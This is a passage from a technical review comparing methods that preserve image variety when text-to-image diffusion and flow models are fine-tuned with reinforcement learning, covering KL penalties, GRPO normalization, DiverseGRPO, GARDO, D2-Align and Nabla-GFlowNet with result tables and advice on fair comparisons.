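Dividing by the standard deviation in step 3, like DRIFT's separate normalization, hides whether a gap in reward is large or trivial. Suppose four fox pictures score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303. Their mean is 0.3015 and their standard deviation is about 0.0011, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four pictures that score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 get the same advantages, although the gaps between them are a hundred times larger. If the differences in the first group are only errors of the reward model, training follows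 them as strongly as real differences in quality.

He and colleagues point out that this happens often with images, because reward models tend to give similar scores to similar pictures. The problem gets worse as the images in a group become more alike, because the standard deviation of their scores shrinks and dividing by it magnifies the remaining differences more.

The division also weakens the KL penalty. If a group's rewards have a standard deviation of $s$, dividing by $s$ has the same effect on the balance between reward and penalty as multiplying the KL weight by $s$. A weight of 0.04 acts like 0.004 when $s=0.1$ and like 0.00004 when $s=0.001$.

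Suppose, as an idealized example, that a generator draws only two kinds of picture, one of which scores slightly higher, and that the base model draws them equally often. In a large group, the difference between their advantages is 2 at first. It grows to 3.3 when the better kind makes up 90% of the images and to 10 when it makes up 99%, whatever the difference in reward. At 99%, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 opposes this with a force of only $0.04\times\log 99\approx0.18$, so the better kind ends up making up almost all the images, even if it scores only 0.001 points higher. The penalty is stronger in real training because it adds up small changes to the whole image at every denoising step.

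The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing. The advantages in the example then range from −0.0015 to 0.0015 in the first group and from −0.15 to 0.15 in the second. He and colleagues tried this without a KL penalty and found a modest benefit. When they rewarded legible text, omitting the division raised variety from 18.2 to 19.4 and lowered text accuracy only from 0.93 to 0.92. With GenEval as the reward, it raised variety from 15.6 to 15.9. The base model's variety was 21.8, so most of the loss remained in both cases.

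Pref-GRPO, which He and colleagues also discuss, has a preference model compare the images in pairs and uses each image's share of wins as its reward. This takes many comparisons, since a group of 24 has 276 pairs. It helps only if the preference model treats nearly equal images as ties. If the higher-scoring image always won, the four foxes would have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and so the same advantages as before.

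Researchers disagree on whether the training signal should fade when all the images in a group score alike. VGPO, another method in Liu, He and Li's survey, adds a term to keep the signal from vanishing. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2026, still divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores in its generic version of GRPO.

### Flow-GRPO with and without a KL penalty

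Liu, Liu and colleagues trained on three rewards, which were GenEval, PickScore and the accuracy of text in the picture. The KL weight was 0.01 for PickScore and 0.04 for the other two. The table's "Trained reward" column gives results on each task's own test prompts. The other scores come from DrawBench, a general set of prompts. DeQA measures technical image quality, such as freedom from distortion.

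| Task | Model | Trained reward | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore on DrawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Base model | 0.63 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| | Without KL | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| | With KL | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Text accuracy | Base model | 0.59 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| | Without KL | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| | With KL | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| PickScore | Base model | 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
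| | Without KL | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 |
| | With KL | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 |

On GenEval and text accuracy, the penalty prevented a large drop in image quality while barely lowering the reward, though it slowed training. Liu, Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, since the penalized model eventually reached the same reward with better image quality. This contradicts Liang and colleagues, who found that a penalty mostly delays reward hacking. However, GenEval scores can't exceed 1. If the unpenalized run continued after its score had levelled off, some of its loss in quality may have come from updates that no longer raised the reward.

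The PickScore runs are more relevant to collapse. Without the penalty, image quality held up but the pictures converged on a single style, and different seeds gave nearly identical results. The penalized model kept its variety and lost only 0.1 points of PickScore. However, the evidence about variety is a set of example pictures, with no measurements.

He and colleagues measured variety for the other two rewards as the average distance between images of the same prompt, using features from the image-recognition network DINOv3. GRPO without a penalty lost 17% of the base model's variety after 600 updates on text accuracy and 29% after 2,000 updates on GenEval. With a KL weight of 0.01 and no division by the standard deviation, it lost 2% on text accuracy and less than 1% on GenEval. But it also gained less reward, reaching 0.86 instead of 0.93 on text accuracy and 0.81 instead of 0.95 on GenEval.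 The comparison therefore can't show how much variety the penalty preserves at equal reward.

The DRIFT experiments found little benefit from a KL penalty on the same generator, probably because its weight was only a tenth of the weight Flow-GRPO used for PickScore.

### DiverseGRPO: rewarding rare clusters

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, leave out the ordinary KL penalty and make two other changes. The first is a bonus for images that belong to a small cluster:

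1. Measure the DreamSim distance $d_{ij}$ between every pair of images made for the prompt.
2. Convert the distances into similarities, $e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma^2}$.
3. Use spectral clustering, which finds groups of points with strong links among themselves, to sort the images into clusters.
4. Give each image a bonus of $\sqrt{N/n}$, where $N$ is the number of images and $n$ is the size of the image's cluster.
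5. Multiply the bonus by 0.7, add it to the reward and compute the advantages as usual.

If 24 fox pictures consist of 16 photographs, 6 cartoons and 2 watercolours, the bonuses are 1.2, 2.0 and 3.5. Without the square root they would be 1.5, 4 and 12, and the two watercolours would dominate the update. If all the clusters are the same size, every image gets the same bonus and it cancels out, so the bonus pushes toward an even mix. The bonus doesn't reward variety within a cluster. If the program always sorts images into a fixed number of clusters, it will also split a group of nearly identical images and reward trivial differences.

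The weight of 0.7 is hard to interpret. In the example, a watercolour gets 1.6 points more than a photograph after weighting, while PickScores in the paper are around 0.88. If the program added the bonus directly to the reward, the bonus would far outweigh it. The tuned models still scored well on quality, so the program probably rescales one of the two numbers first.

The second change is a constraint on the early denoising steps. Liu, Huang and colleagues let images share their first steps and then continue separately. The first third of the process accounted for about 66% of the total change in variety. As in diffusion models, an ordinary KL penalty is weakest in just those steps. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the penalty for one step works out as

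$$\mathrm{KL}_t=\frac{h}{2}\Big(\frac1a+\frac a2\Big)^2\,\frac{1-t}{t}\,\|v_\theta-v_{\text{base}}\|^2 .$$

The factor $(1-t)/t$ is 0.11 at $t=0.9$, near the start, and 9 at $t=0.1$, near the end, so the KL divergence penalizes the same change in velocity 81 times more at the later point. DiverseGRPO replaces the KL divergence with half the squared distance between the two models' predicted means. For steps of equal length, this gives the same change in velocity the same penalty at every step. DiverseGRPO applies this penalty only to the first four steps, out of 10 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 6 for FLUX.1-dev, a larger flow-matching model with 12 billion parameters. The later steps are trained on the reward without this penalty.

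The table compares DiverseGRPO with Flow-GRPO. Variety is measured with DreamSim. FID is the distance from the base model's images, so lower is better. HPSv3 is a newer human-preference model.

| Generator and trained reward | Method | DreamSim variety | FID | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 0.128 | 56.2 | 1.37 | 0.881 |
| | DiverseGRPO | 0.152 | 43.1 | 1.40 | 0.884 |
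| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 0.138 | 68.7 | 1.35 | 0.875 |
| | DiverseGRPO | 0.158 | 62.5 | 1.40 | 0.878 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | Flow-GRPO | 0.163 | 34.0 | 1.30 | 0.845 |
| | DiverseGRPO | 0.185 | 29.8 | 1.32 | 0.846 |

Liu, Huang and colleagues report that DiverseGRPO increases semantic diversity by 13% to 18%. Its quality scores are also slightly higher in every case, so it didn't gain variety by giving up reward. But the figures don't include the base model's variety, so they don't show how much of the original loss of variety the method prevents.

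The larger problem is the baseline, Flow-GRPO, which Liu, Huang and colleagues ran without its KL penalty because the penalty slowed the improvement in quality too much. Flow-GRPO's PickScore experiment suggests that a penalized model can reach nearly the same reward and remain visibly varied if it trains for longer. DiverseGRPO may only be a faster way to achieve a similar result. That would still be useful, but a fair test would need a penalized baseline trained for longer.

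In the ablation, the early-step constraint alone improved the trade-off between quality and variety, and adding the cluster bonus improved it further. Increasing the bonus weight up to 3 increased variety, but a weight of 5 added little more late in training. Constraining more than four steps also had limited benefit and took more computation, since each constrained step needs an extra pass through the base network.

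### GARDO: penalizing only suspicious images

DiverseGRPO constrains every image in the early steps. GARDO is based on the idea that a penalty is needed only where the reward is wrong. If a picture of a shop sign scores highly because the text is correct and the picture is good, there is no reason to penalize the model.

To find suspicious images, the program also scores each image with the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. An image's uncertainty is the share of the batch it beats on the trained reward, minus the average share it beats on the other two. For example, an image that beats 90% of the batch on text accuracy, 30% on the aesthetic score and 50% on ImageReward has an uncertainty of $0.9-0.4=0.5$. At first, only the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty get a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.04. The program raises this share when the average uncertainty reaches a new high and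 lowers it when the average reaches a new low.

GARDO also replaces the base model in the penalty with a recent copy of the tuned model. It makes a new copy whenever the KL divergence exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 updates at the latest. This keeps an outdated reference from blocking progress, but the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the base model. The tilt toward high rewards can build up with each reset, as it does when a model is repeatedly retrained on reward-weighted images.

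GARDO therefore uses a third component to protect variety. It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, but leaves negative advantages unchanged so that a bad image isn't rewarded for being unusual.

He and colleagues say this amplifies the advantages of varied images. As printed, however, the formula mostly shrinks them, because it multiplies them by cosine distances, which are usually well below 1 for images of the same prompt. In the earlier group of three similar foxes and one different fox, suppose the nearest-neighbour distances are 0.1 and 0.6. If the different fox has the higher reward, its advantage falls from 1.73 to 1.04. If the similar foxes have the higher reward, their advantages fall from 0.58 to 0.06, while the different fox's advantage stays at −1.73. GARDO thus slows the reinforcement of near-copies, but it doesn't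 reduce the penalty on an unusual image with a below-average reward.

The table shows the results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The text-accuracy models trained for 600 updates and the GenEval models for 2,000.

| Trained reward | Method | Reward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy | Base model | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| | GRPO | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
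| | GRPO with KL, no division | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| | GARDO without diversity weights | 0.91 | 22.41 | 9.22 | 19.9 |
| | GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| GenEval | Base model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| | GRPO | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| | GRPO with KL, no division | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| | GARDO without diversity weights | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| | GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

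On GenEval, GARDO reached the same reward as unpenalized GRPO with 60% more variety, and its images were more varied than the base model's. Without the diversity weights, GARDO still kept more variety than GRPO at the same GenEval score, so the selective penalty helps by itself and the weights added the rest of the gain. GARDO's main advantage over the ordinary KL penalty is speed, because GRPO with that penalty had gained much less reward after the same number of updates.

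A counting test shows the drawback of a fixed reference more clearly. He et al. trained models on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The base model drew the right number 1% of the time, GRPO with a KL penalty weight of 0.04 managed 9%, GRPO without the penalty 28%, and GARDO 38%.

The results for variety depend on the training algorithm. He and colleagues also added GARDO to DiffusionNFT, which tunes the velocity directly without computing the probabilities of denoising steps. With GenEval as the reward, variety fell from the base model's 21.8 to 11.8 without a penalty and to 14.6 with GARDO, which is still a loss of a third. All these figures come from rewards for counting, placing or spelling things correctly. He and colleagues also tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, a reward for human taste, but they report only reward and quality for that run.

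One update took about 49 seconds on eight A800 GPUs, so 2,000 updates take about 27 hours. The two extra reward models add very little to that time.

### D2-Align: changing what the reward prefers

DiverseGRPO and GARDO keep the reward model as it is. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead try to remove the reward model's bias. Their example is HPSv2.1, which gives high scores to smooth, glossy pictures even when the prompt asks for something else. They noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy picture.

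Their method, D2-Align, learns a correction of this kind as a vector instead of a word. HPSv2.1 turns the prompt into a vector $e$ and compares it with the image's vector. D2-Align adds and subtracts a learned vector $b$ and then extrapolates:

$$e_\pm=\mathrm{normalize}(e\pm b),\qquad \tilde e=e_-+\omega\,(e_+-e_-),\qquad \omega=1.5 .$$

Training first adjusts $b$ for 3,000 steps, with the generator fixed, to maximize the scores of the generator's images. It then fixes $b$ and trains the generator on the corrected reward for 20 steps. D2-Align trains the generator by direct reward backpropagation rather than GRPO, but Chen and colleagues also tested the learned vector inside DanceGRPO.

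D2-Align's correction may remove a bias by acting as a mild penalty for leaving the base model, measured in the reward model's own features. Without the normalization, $\tilde e$ is $e+2b$, so the correction adds a fixed preference for images whose vectors point along $b$. The first stage chooses $b$ to suit the untuned generator's images, so $b$ should point toward whatever those images have in common, and the corrected reward would then favour keeping it. Jena and colleagues' lemma still applies to the corrected reward, so enough training would lead to collapse.

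### Testing for variety across prompts

To measure the loss of variety, Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts divided equally among four aspects of a picture:

- **Faces:** portraits of people who differ in age, sex, ethnicity and features. The score is the average similarity between faces, so lower is better.
- **Style:** pictures in 27 artistic styles. The score estimates how much of a large collection of real art the pictures cover.
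- **Layout:** two to five objects of one kind. The score measures how little the objects' positions overlap between images of the same prompt.
- **Tone:** pictures with a requested saturation, contrast or brightness. The score adds up the spread of all three.

The table shows these scores for FLUX.1-dev tuned on HPSv2.1. SRPO is another method that backpropagates through the reward.

| Model | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Face similarity | Style | Layout | Tone |
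|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.310 | 1.670 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 1.703 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 1.664 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| DanceGRPO with the learned vector | 0.319 | 1.677 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 1.533 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D2-Align | 0.343 | 1.771 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

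Both GRPO methods lost variety on all four aspects. Flow-GRPO's style score fell by three quarters, so the model had largely stopped drawing in the style the prompt asked for. This failure is serious, but it differs from collapse in the strict sense. For faces, style and tone, DivGenBench compares images made for different prompts, so a model could score well even if it ignored the seed. Only the layout score compares images made for the same prompt, but it treats two images with different numbers of objects as less similar, so a model that often draws the wrong number can appear more varied.

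D2-Align has the best scores for faces, style and layout, and the highest ImageReward. In a blind test with 20 people and 100 prompts, it also received 48% of the votes for overall preference, the most of five models. However, its HPSv2.1 score rose only 58% as much as Flow-GRPO's. D2-Align trained the generator for 20 steps, while the two GRPO methods trained for 300. These steps aren't directly comparable, but an earlier Flow-GRPO checkpoint that matched D2-Align's HPSv2.1 score might have kept much more variety than the final one.

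The experiment with DanceGRPO is better controlled, because only the reward changed. The learned vector restored all four variety scores to the base model's level or better, but it also removed most of the gain in HPSv2.1, which rose by 0.009 instead of 0.051. Even if the lost gain was all reward hacking, the pictures hardly improved by other measures. ImageReward was only 0.007 above the base model's, and the aesthetic score was slightly below it. The corrected model may therefore have kept its variety mainly because it had learned so little.

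Adding a second reward also reduced the loss of variety. When Chen and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO on both HPSv2.1 and CLIP's measure of fit to the prompt, face similarity fell from 0.391 to 0.276, the style score rose from 0.044 to 0.133 and the layout score rose from 0.389 to 0.506. The HPSv2.1 score fell from 0.367 to 0.343, which D2-Align matched when trained on HPSv2.1 alone. D2-Align's images were still more varied on all four aspects, with a style score of 0.253 and a layout score of 0.636. This is the experiments' closest comparison of D2-Align and GRPO at equal reward, although the GRPO model was also trained on CLIP.

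## Which methods keep the most variety for the reward they reach?

None of the experiments above covers all the methods, and most tests of a new method come from the people who invented it. Two comparisons cover several approaches. In one, annealed importance guidance (AIG), which uses the base model for the early denoising steps, did better than KL penalties and LoRA scaling. In the other, Nabla-GFlowNet did better than DRaFT and earlier GFlowNet methods, at least on the aesthetic score. Neither comparison includes both AIG and Nabla-GFlowNet.

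### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of methods has to be made at equal reward, because after equal training time the slower learner tends to look more varied. For example, after a training time of 5, the idealized learner from the discussion of KL penalties has 1.9 effective kinds of fox without a penalty and 2.6 with a KL weight of 0.1. But the penalized learner also has less reward (5.78 instead of 5.88), and it loses the extra variety once its reward catches up.

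Testing one model per method is also not enough to compare methods. Most methods have a setting, such as a KL weight or a LoRA factor, that trades variety for reward. Trying several settings and plotting the results gives the method's reward-diversity frontier, the best variety it can keep at each level of reward. If two methods' frontiers cross, one method is better for mild tuning and the other for strong tuning.

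There is also a trivial way to exchange reward for variety, which any serious method should beat. For each seed, the program tosses a weighted coin and uses either the tuned model or the base model. If the tuned model makes a share $m$ of the pictures, the average reward is the weighted average of the two models' rewards. If variety means the variance of the images' features, the mixture has

$$V=m\,V_{\text{tuned}}+(1-m)\,V_{\text{base}}+m(1-m)\,\|\mu_{\text{tuned}}-\mu_{\text{base}}\|^2 ,$$

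where $\mu$ is the average feature vector of each model's images. The last term is never negative, so the variety is at least the weighted average too. The mixture isn't a good generator, because the base model's pictures are no better than before. But if a method's result lies below the straight line between the base model and some other tuned model, a coin toss would have done better.

Methods also have to be compared on the same measure of variety. When Liu, Huang and colleagues compared one DiverseGRPO model with one Flow-GRPO model, DiverseGRPO led by 19% on DreamSim and by 184% on BeyondFID, which measures closeness to the base model. Percentages from different papers therefore can't be compared. The measure also shouldn't be one that a method trains on. DRIFT, for example, trains on DreamSim distances, and DistWise, a 2026 method described in *Distribution-Based Regularization for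 Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, trains on the FID between its own images and real ones.

A method that raises its reward by exploiting the reward model's flaws loses variety without making better images. A comparison that uses only the reward the method was trained on would count this as success, so it also needs a second reward model or human judges.

### Guidance, LoRA scaling and KL penalties

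Jena and colleagues plotted frontiers for all three methods, using the same generators and rewards as their KL experiment (Stable Diffusion 1.4 and XL, each tuned on PickScore and on HPSv2). Besides the eight KL weights, they tried seven AIG exponents between 1 and 5 and a range of LoRA factors for each of the four combinations.

The reward scores come from more than 1,600 prompts in PartiPrompts, a general test set, and from four sets of 800 prompts, one each for photographs, paintings, anime and concept art. The variety scores come from comparing 50 images for each of 40 prompts with the base model's images by FID, recall and spectral distance.

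AIG had the best trade-off between reward and variety in all four combinations. LoRA scaling came close by FID, but had lower recall and a larger spectral distance, especially on Stable Diffusion XL. This may be because FID also counts a shift in average style. Scaling down the learned change moves the style back toward the base model, which lowers FID even if some kinds of picture are still missing.

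AIG's first place is more certain than the order of the other two, which, as noted earlier, depended on the reward.

The main weakness of these frontiers is that they score images with the same reward used for tuning. If Yan and colleagues are right that tuning exaggerates details in the last denoising steps, this exaggeration may raise AIG's score on that reward.

At a given level of variety, AIG's pictures matched the prompts better than LoRA scaling's did on PartiPrompts and on three of the four other prompt sets, as measured by CLIP score, which is only a partial check. The exception was the photograph set. Tuning had made the pictures look like cartoons even when the prompt asked for a photo, and AIG kept more of this look than LoRA scaling did.

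Two details of the experiment also favour AIG. First, the KL penalty's gradient passed through only the last denoising step, where the penalty does little for variety. Second, both models in each comparison used the same seeds. AIG starts every picture with the base model, so its picture for a given seed is probably close to the base model's, which improves recall and FID. An equally varied model whose pictures for those seeds differed from the base model's would score worse.

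### What people preferred

Jena and colleagues also asked 36 people to compare AIG with DRaFT and collected more than 1,500 votes. In each comparison, participants saw nine images from each model side by side, all for one of the 40 prompts. They answered questions about diversity, quality and match with the prompt, and could call the two sets equal.

Showing people nine pictures at once is a good way to test for collapse, since they can see whether the pictures repeat. Participants favoured AIG on diversity and quality, and it did no worse on matching the prompt. The results were similar for all four combinations of generator and reward. Some people voted much more often than others, but giving each person equal weight hardly changed the results.

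The study supports AIG's claim to keep quality high, because its judgments came from people rather than from PickScore or HPSv2. But it compared AIG only with DRaFT without any protection against collapse. People preferred AIG to a collapsed model, and they might also have preferred LoRA scaling or a KL penalty to that model.

### Nabla-GFlowNet and its competitors

Liu, Xiao and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on three rewards, with three runs of 200 updates per method. The table shows the average results. Variety is the variance of DreamSim features over 64 images, multiplied by 100. DRaFT-1 is last-step DRaFT, and DRaFT-LV is its low-variance version. "DAG-DB, residual" adds the base model to DAG-DB's target. The second-to-last row omits one of Nabla-GFlowNet's two gradient conditions.

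| Method | Aesthetic score | Variety | HPSv2 | Variety | ImageReward | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.83 | 35.9 | 0.238 | 37.8 | −0.04 | 41.1 |
| DDPO | 6.68 | 33.0 | 0.252 | 3.49 | 0.03 | 38.5 |
| ReFL | 9.53 | 8.2 | 0.367 | 19.8 | 0.14 | 36.5 |
| DRaFT-1 | 10.16 | 4.2 | 0.370 | 19.0 | 0.16 | 37.3 |
| DRaFT-LV | 10.21 | 6.4 | 0.375 | 21.1 | 0.14 | 37.6 |
| DAG-DB | 7.73 | 15.9 | 0.252 | 32.5 | 0.47 | 26.8 |
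| DAG-DB, residual | 7.20 | 19.4 | 0.255 | 32.5 | 0.65 | 25.5 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet, one condition | 7.86 | 29.2 | 0.353 | 24.4 | 0.53 | 35.9 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 7.90 | 29.7 | 0.353 | 24.4 | 0.22 | 39.9 |

DDPO's variety of 3.49 on HPSv2 is probably a misprint for 34.9. A value of 3.49 would mean that variety had almost totally collapsed in a model whose reward had hardly changed. By FID, the same model was also closer to the base model than any other model tuned on HPSv2 (681, compared with 1,222 for DRaFT-1).

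On the aesthetic score, Nabla-GFlowNet kept 83% of the base model's variety, compared with 12% for DRaFT-1, but made 48% of DRaFT-1's gain in reward. These figures don't show which method keeps more variety at a given reward, because the two models reached very different rewards. Liu, Xiao and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest average reward for each method. For DRaFT-1, collapse was probably far advanced by that point. An earlier DRaFT-1 checkpoint with a score of 7.90 might have kept much more variety.

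A coin toss that used DRaFT-1 for 48% of the seeds and the base model for the rest would match Nabla-GFlowNet's reward of 7.90, with a variety of at least 20.8. Nabla-GFlowNet's variety of 29.7 is well above this minimum, though the mixture's actual variety would be higher than 20.8 because the two models' pictures differ in style. DAG-DB did worse than the coin toss. Its variety was 15.9 at a reward of 7.73, while a coin toss with the same reward would have a variety of at least 22.0.

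DDPO learned slowly, but the table doesn't show that it lost more variety than necessary for the reward it gained. Using a coin toss to choose between the base model and Nabla-GFlowNet for each image would match DDPO's score of 6.68 with a variety of at least 33.3, which is close to DDPO's 33.0.

Liu, Xiao and colleagues also plotted reward against variety for checkpoints saved every five updates, which is a much fairer comparison than the table. In their plots for the aesthetic score, Nabla-GFlowNet generally had a better trade-off between reward and variety than ReFL and both versions of DRaFT. This is the best evidence for Nabla-GFlowNet, although quality is again measured only by the reward used for tuning.

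The other two rewards give different rankings. With HPSv2, Nabla-GFlowNet achieved 87% of DRaFT-1's reward gain and kept 65% of the base model's variety, while DRaFT-1 kept 50%. But choosing randomly between the base model and DRaFT-LV would match Nabla-GFlowNet's reward with a variety of at least 23.8. Nabla-GFlowNet's variety was 24.4, with a standard deviation of 0.9 across runs, so this result alone doesn't show a clear advantage over random choice.

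DRaFT and ReFL barely raised the ImageReward score in 200 updates and so lost little variety. The full Nabla-GFlowNet had both a higher score and more variety than DRaFT, ReFL or DDPO. The residual version of DAG-DB reached the highest score but lost the most variety, keeping 62% of the base model's. Nabla-GFlowNet with one condition came close to that score and kept 87%. A method's rank thus depends heavily on the reward, and the aesthetic score, which doesn't take the prompt into account, may not be typical.

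### Comparisons at equal reward

Kang and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison. They plotted two measures of variety and the scores from two outside reward models against the trained reward, with three training runs per method. An earlier section gives the results for training on the aesthetic score. When they trained on HPSv2 instead, SQDF's images again matched the prompt best and varied the most at equal reward, ahead of those from DDPO, ReFL and DRaFT.

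SQDF also beat KL-penalized DRaFT and DDPO on most measures. For that comparison, the SQDF paper set DRaFT's default KL weight so that its penalty was about as large on average as SQDF's. Neither comparison includes AIG, LoRA scaling or any GFlowNet.

SQDF is also slow to train. On two RTX 4090 graphics cards, one update took 62 seconds with the aesthetic score and 401 seconds with HPSv2. A full run of 2,000 updates on the aesthetic score takes about 34 hours, and 500 updates on HPSv2 take about 56 hours. To get a frontier, a developer has to repeat the run for every KL weight.

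Liu and colleagues' newer tests of DRIFT cover a wider range of methods, including DDPO, GRPO with and without a KL penalty, GARDO, DiverseGRPO and Nabla-GFlowNet. They also include CADS, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds noise to the prompt's vectors during generation to make the pictures more varied. As explained earlier, DRIFT's headline gains over these methods don't come from matched models, and the baselines don't include LoRA scaling or AIG.

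*iADD* (2026) tests a new policy-optimization method by comparing variety at a fixed reward of 0.38 and reward at a fixed variety of 1.285. This is a good design because a penalty can't score better just by slowing training. DPOK's KL penalty reduced reward hacking in these tests but did not match iADD, which has no penalty.

Other researchers leave the penalty out. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), which proposes a faster replacement for Flow-GRPO, turned it off in its main experiments so that only the training algorithms would differ. Liu, Huang and colleagues also left it out of their Flow-GRPO baseline. Such experiments can show which algorithm learns faster, but they don't compare new algorithms with a baseline that uses the penalty, the most common protection for variety. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization* says the best general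 way to keep variation is an open problem.

One promising kind of penalty is missing from all these comparisons. *Distribution-Based Regularization* points out that most methods for flow-matching models penalize changes in velocity, which limits how the model generates images without directly controlling which images it produces. DDRL, a method from 2025, instead uses the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions:

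$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p)=\sum_x p_{\text{base}}(x)\log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p(x)} .$$

The forward divergence grows without limit if the tuned model stops drawing something that the base model draws. For the collapsed fox model, which draws oil paintings 98.6% of the time, the forward divergence is 5.1 and the ordinary one is 2.2. If the model drew only oil paintings, the ordinary divergence would rise only to 2.3, while the forward one would be infinite. DDRL estimates the forward divergence with a training loss on real pictures or on the base model's own samples.

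### The methods side by side

The methods differ in compute mainly because they need different numbers of training runs. For one generator and one reward, training with Jena and colleagues' eight KL weights took 256 GPU-hours in total, compared with 32 for all the settings of AIG and LoRA scaling.

The last column of the table rates the evidence that a method keeps variety across seeds at a given reward. A method with weak evidence here may still be good at preventing reward hacking. "No" in the fourth column means changing the method's own setting requires new training. A developer can still apply AIG to the tuned model, or scale its LoRA if it has one.

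| Method | What it needs | Training runs | Adjustable afterwards? | Evidence on variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Saved checkpoints | One | Yes, by choosing a checkpoint | Weak: lost to LoRA scaling in a test that didn't measure variety |
| KL penalty | A base-model pass at each penalized step | One per KL weight | No | Mixed: helped visibly in Flow-GRPO, behind AIG on DRaFT |
| LoRA scaling | A model tuned with LoRA | One | Yes | Fair: near AIG by FID, behind it by recall |
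| AIG | Both models during generation | One | Yes | Fair: best of three methods in four combinations, judged by the trained reward |
| HRF and SGPO | A choice of denoising steps or stages | One per setting | No | Weak: SGPO barely ahead of DPOK |
| Several reward models | Extra reward models and their weights | One per weighting, or one per reward if merged | Only if merged | Weak: few measurements across seeds |
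| Flattened reward (RSA-FT) | A differentiable reward | One per setting | No | None across seeds |
| Adjoint Matching | A differentiable reward and a noisy sampler | One per KL weight | No | Fair: clearly ahead of last-step DRaFT, barely ahead of full DRaFT |
| SQDF | A differentiable reward and a consistency model | One per KL weight | No | Fairly strong: ahead at equal reward, with outside judges |
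| DRIFT and DiverseGRPO | A feature network and groups of images | One per bonus weight | No | Fair: ahead of GRPO, but against weak or missing KL penalties |
| GARDO | Two extra reward models and a feature network | One per setting | No | Good for counting objects, unmeasured for human taste |
| D2-Align | A differentiable reward and a learned correction | One per setting | No | Weak: mostly compares images of different prompts |
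| DAG and RTB | Reward scores; DAG also needs a flow network | One per multiplier | No | Mixed: DAG usually beat DDPO, RTB only matched DPOK |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | A differentiable reward and a second network | One per multiplier | No | Fair: ahead on the aesthetic score, unclear on HPSv2 |
| VGG-Flow | A differentiable reward and a second network | One per penalty weight | No | Fair: ahead of ReFL at nearly equal reward on two rewards |
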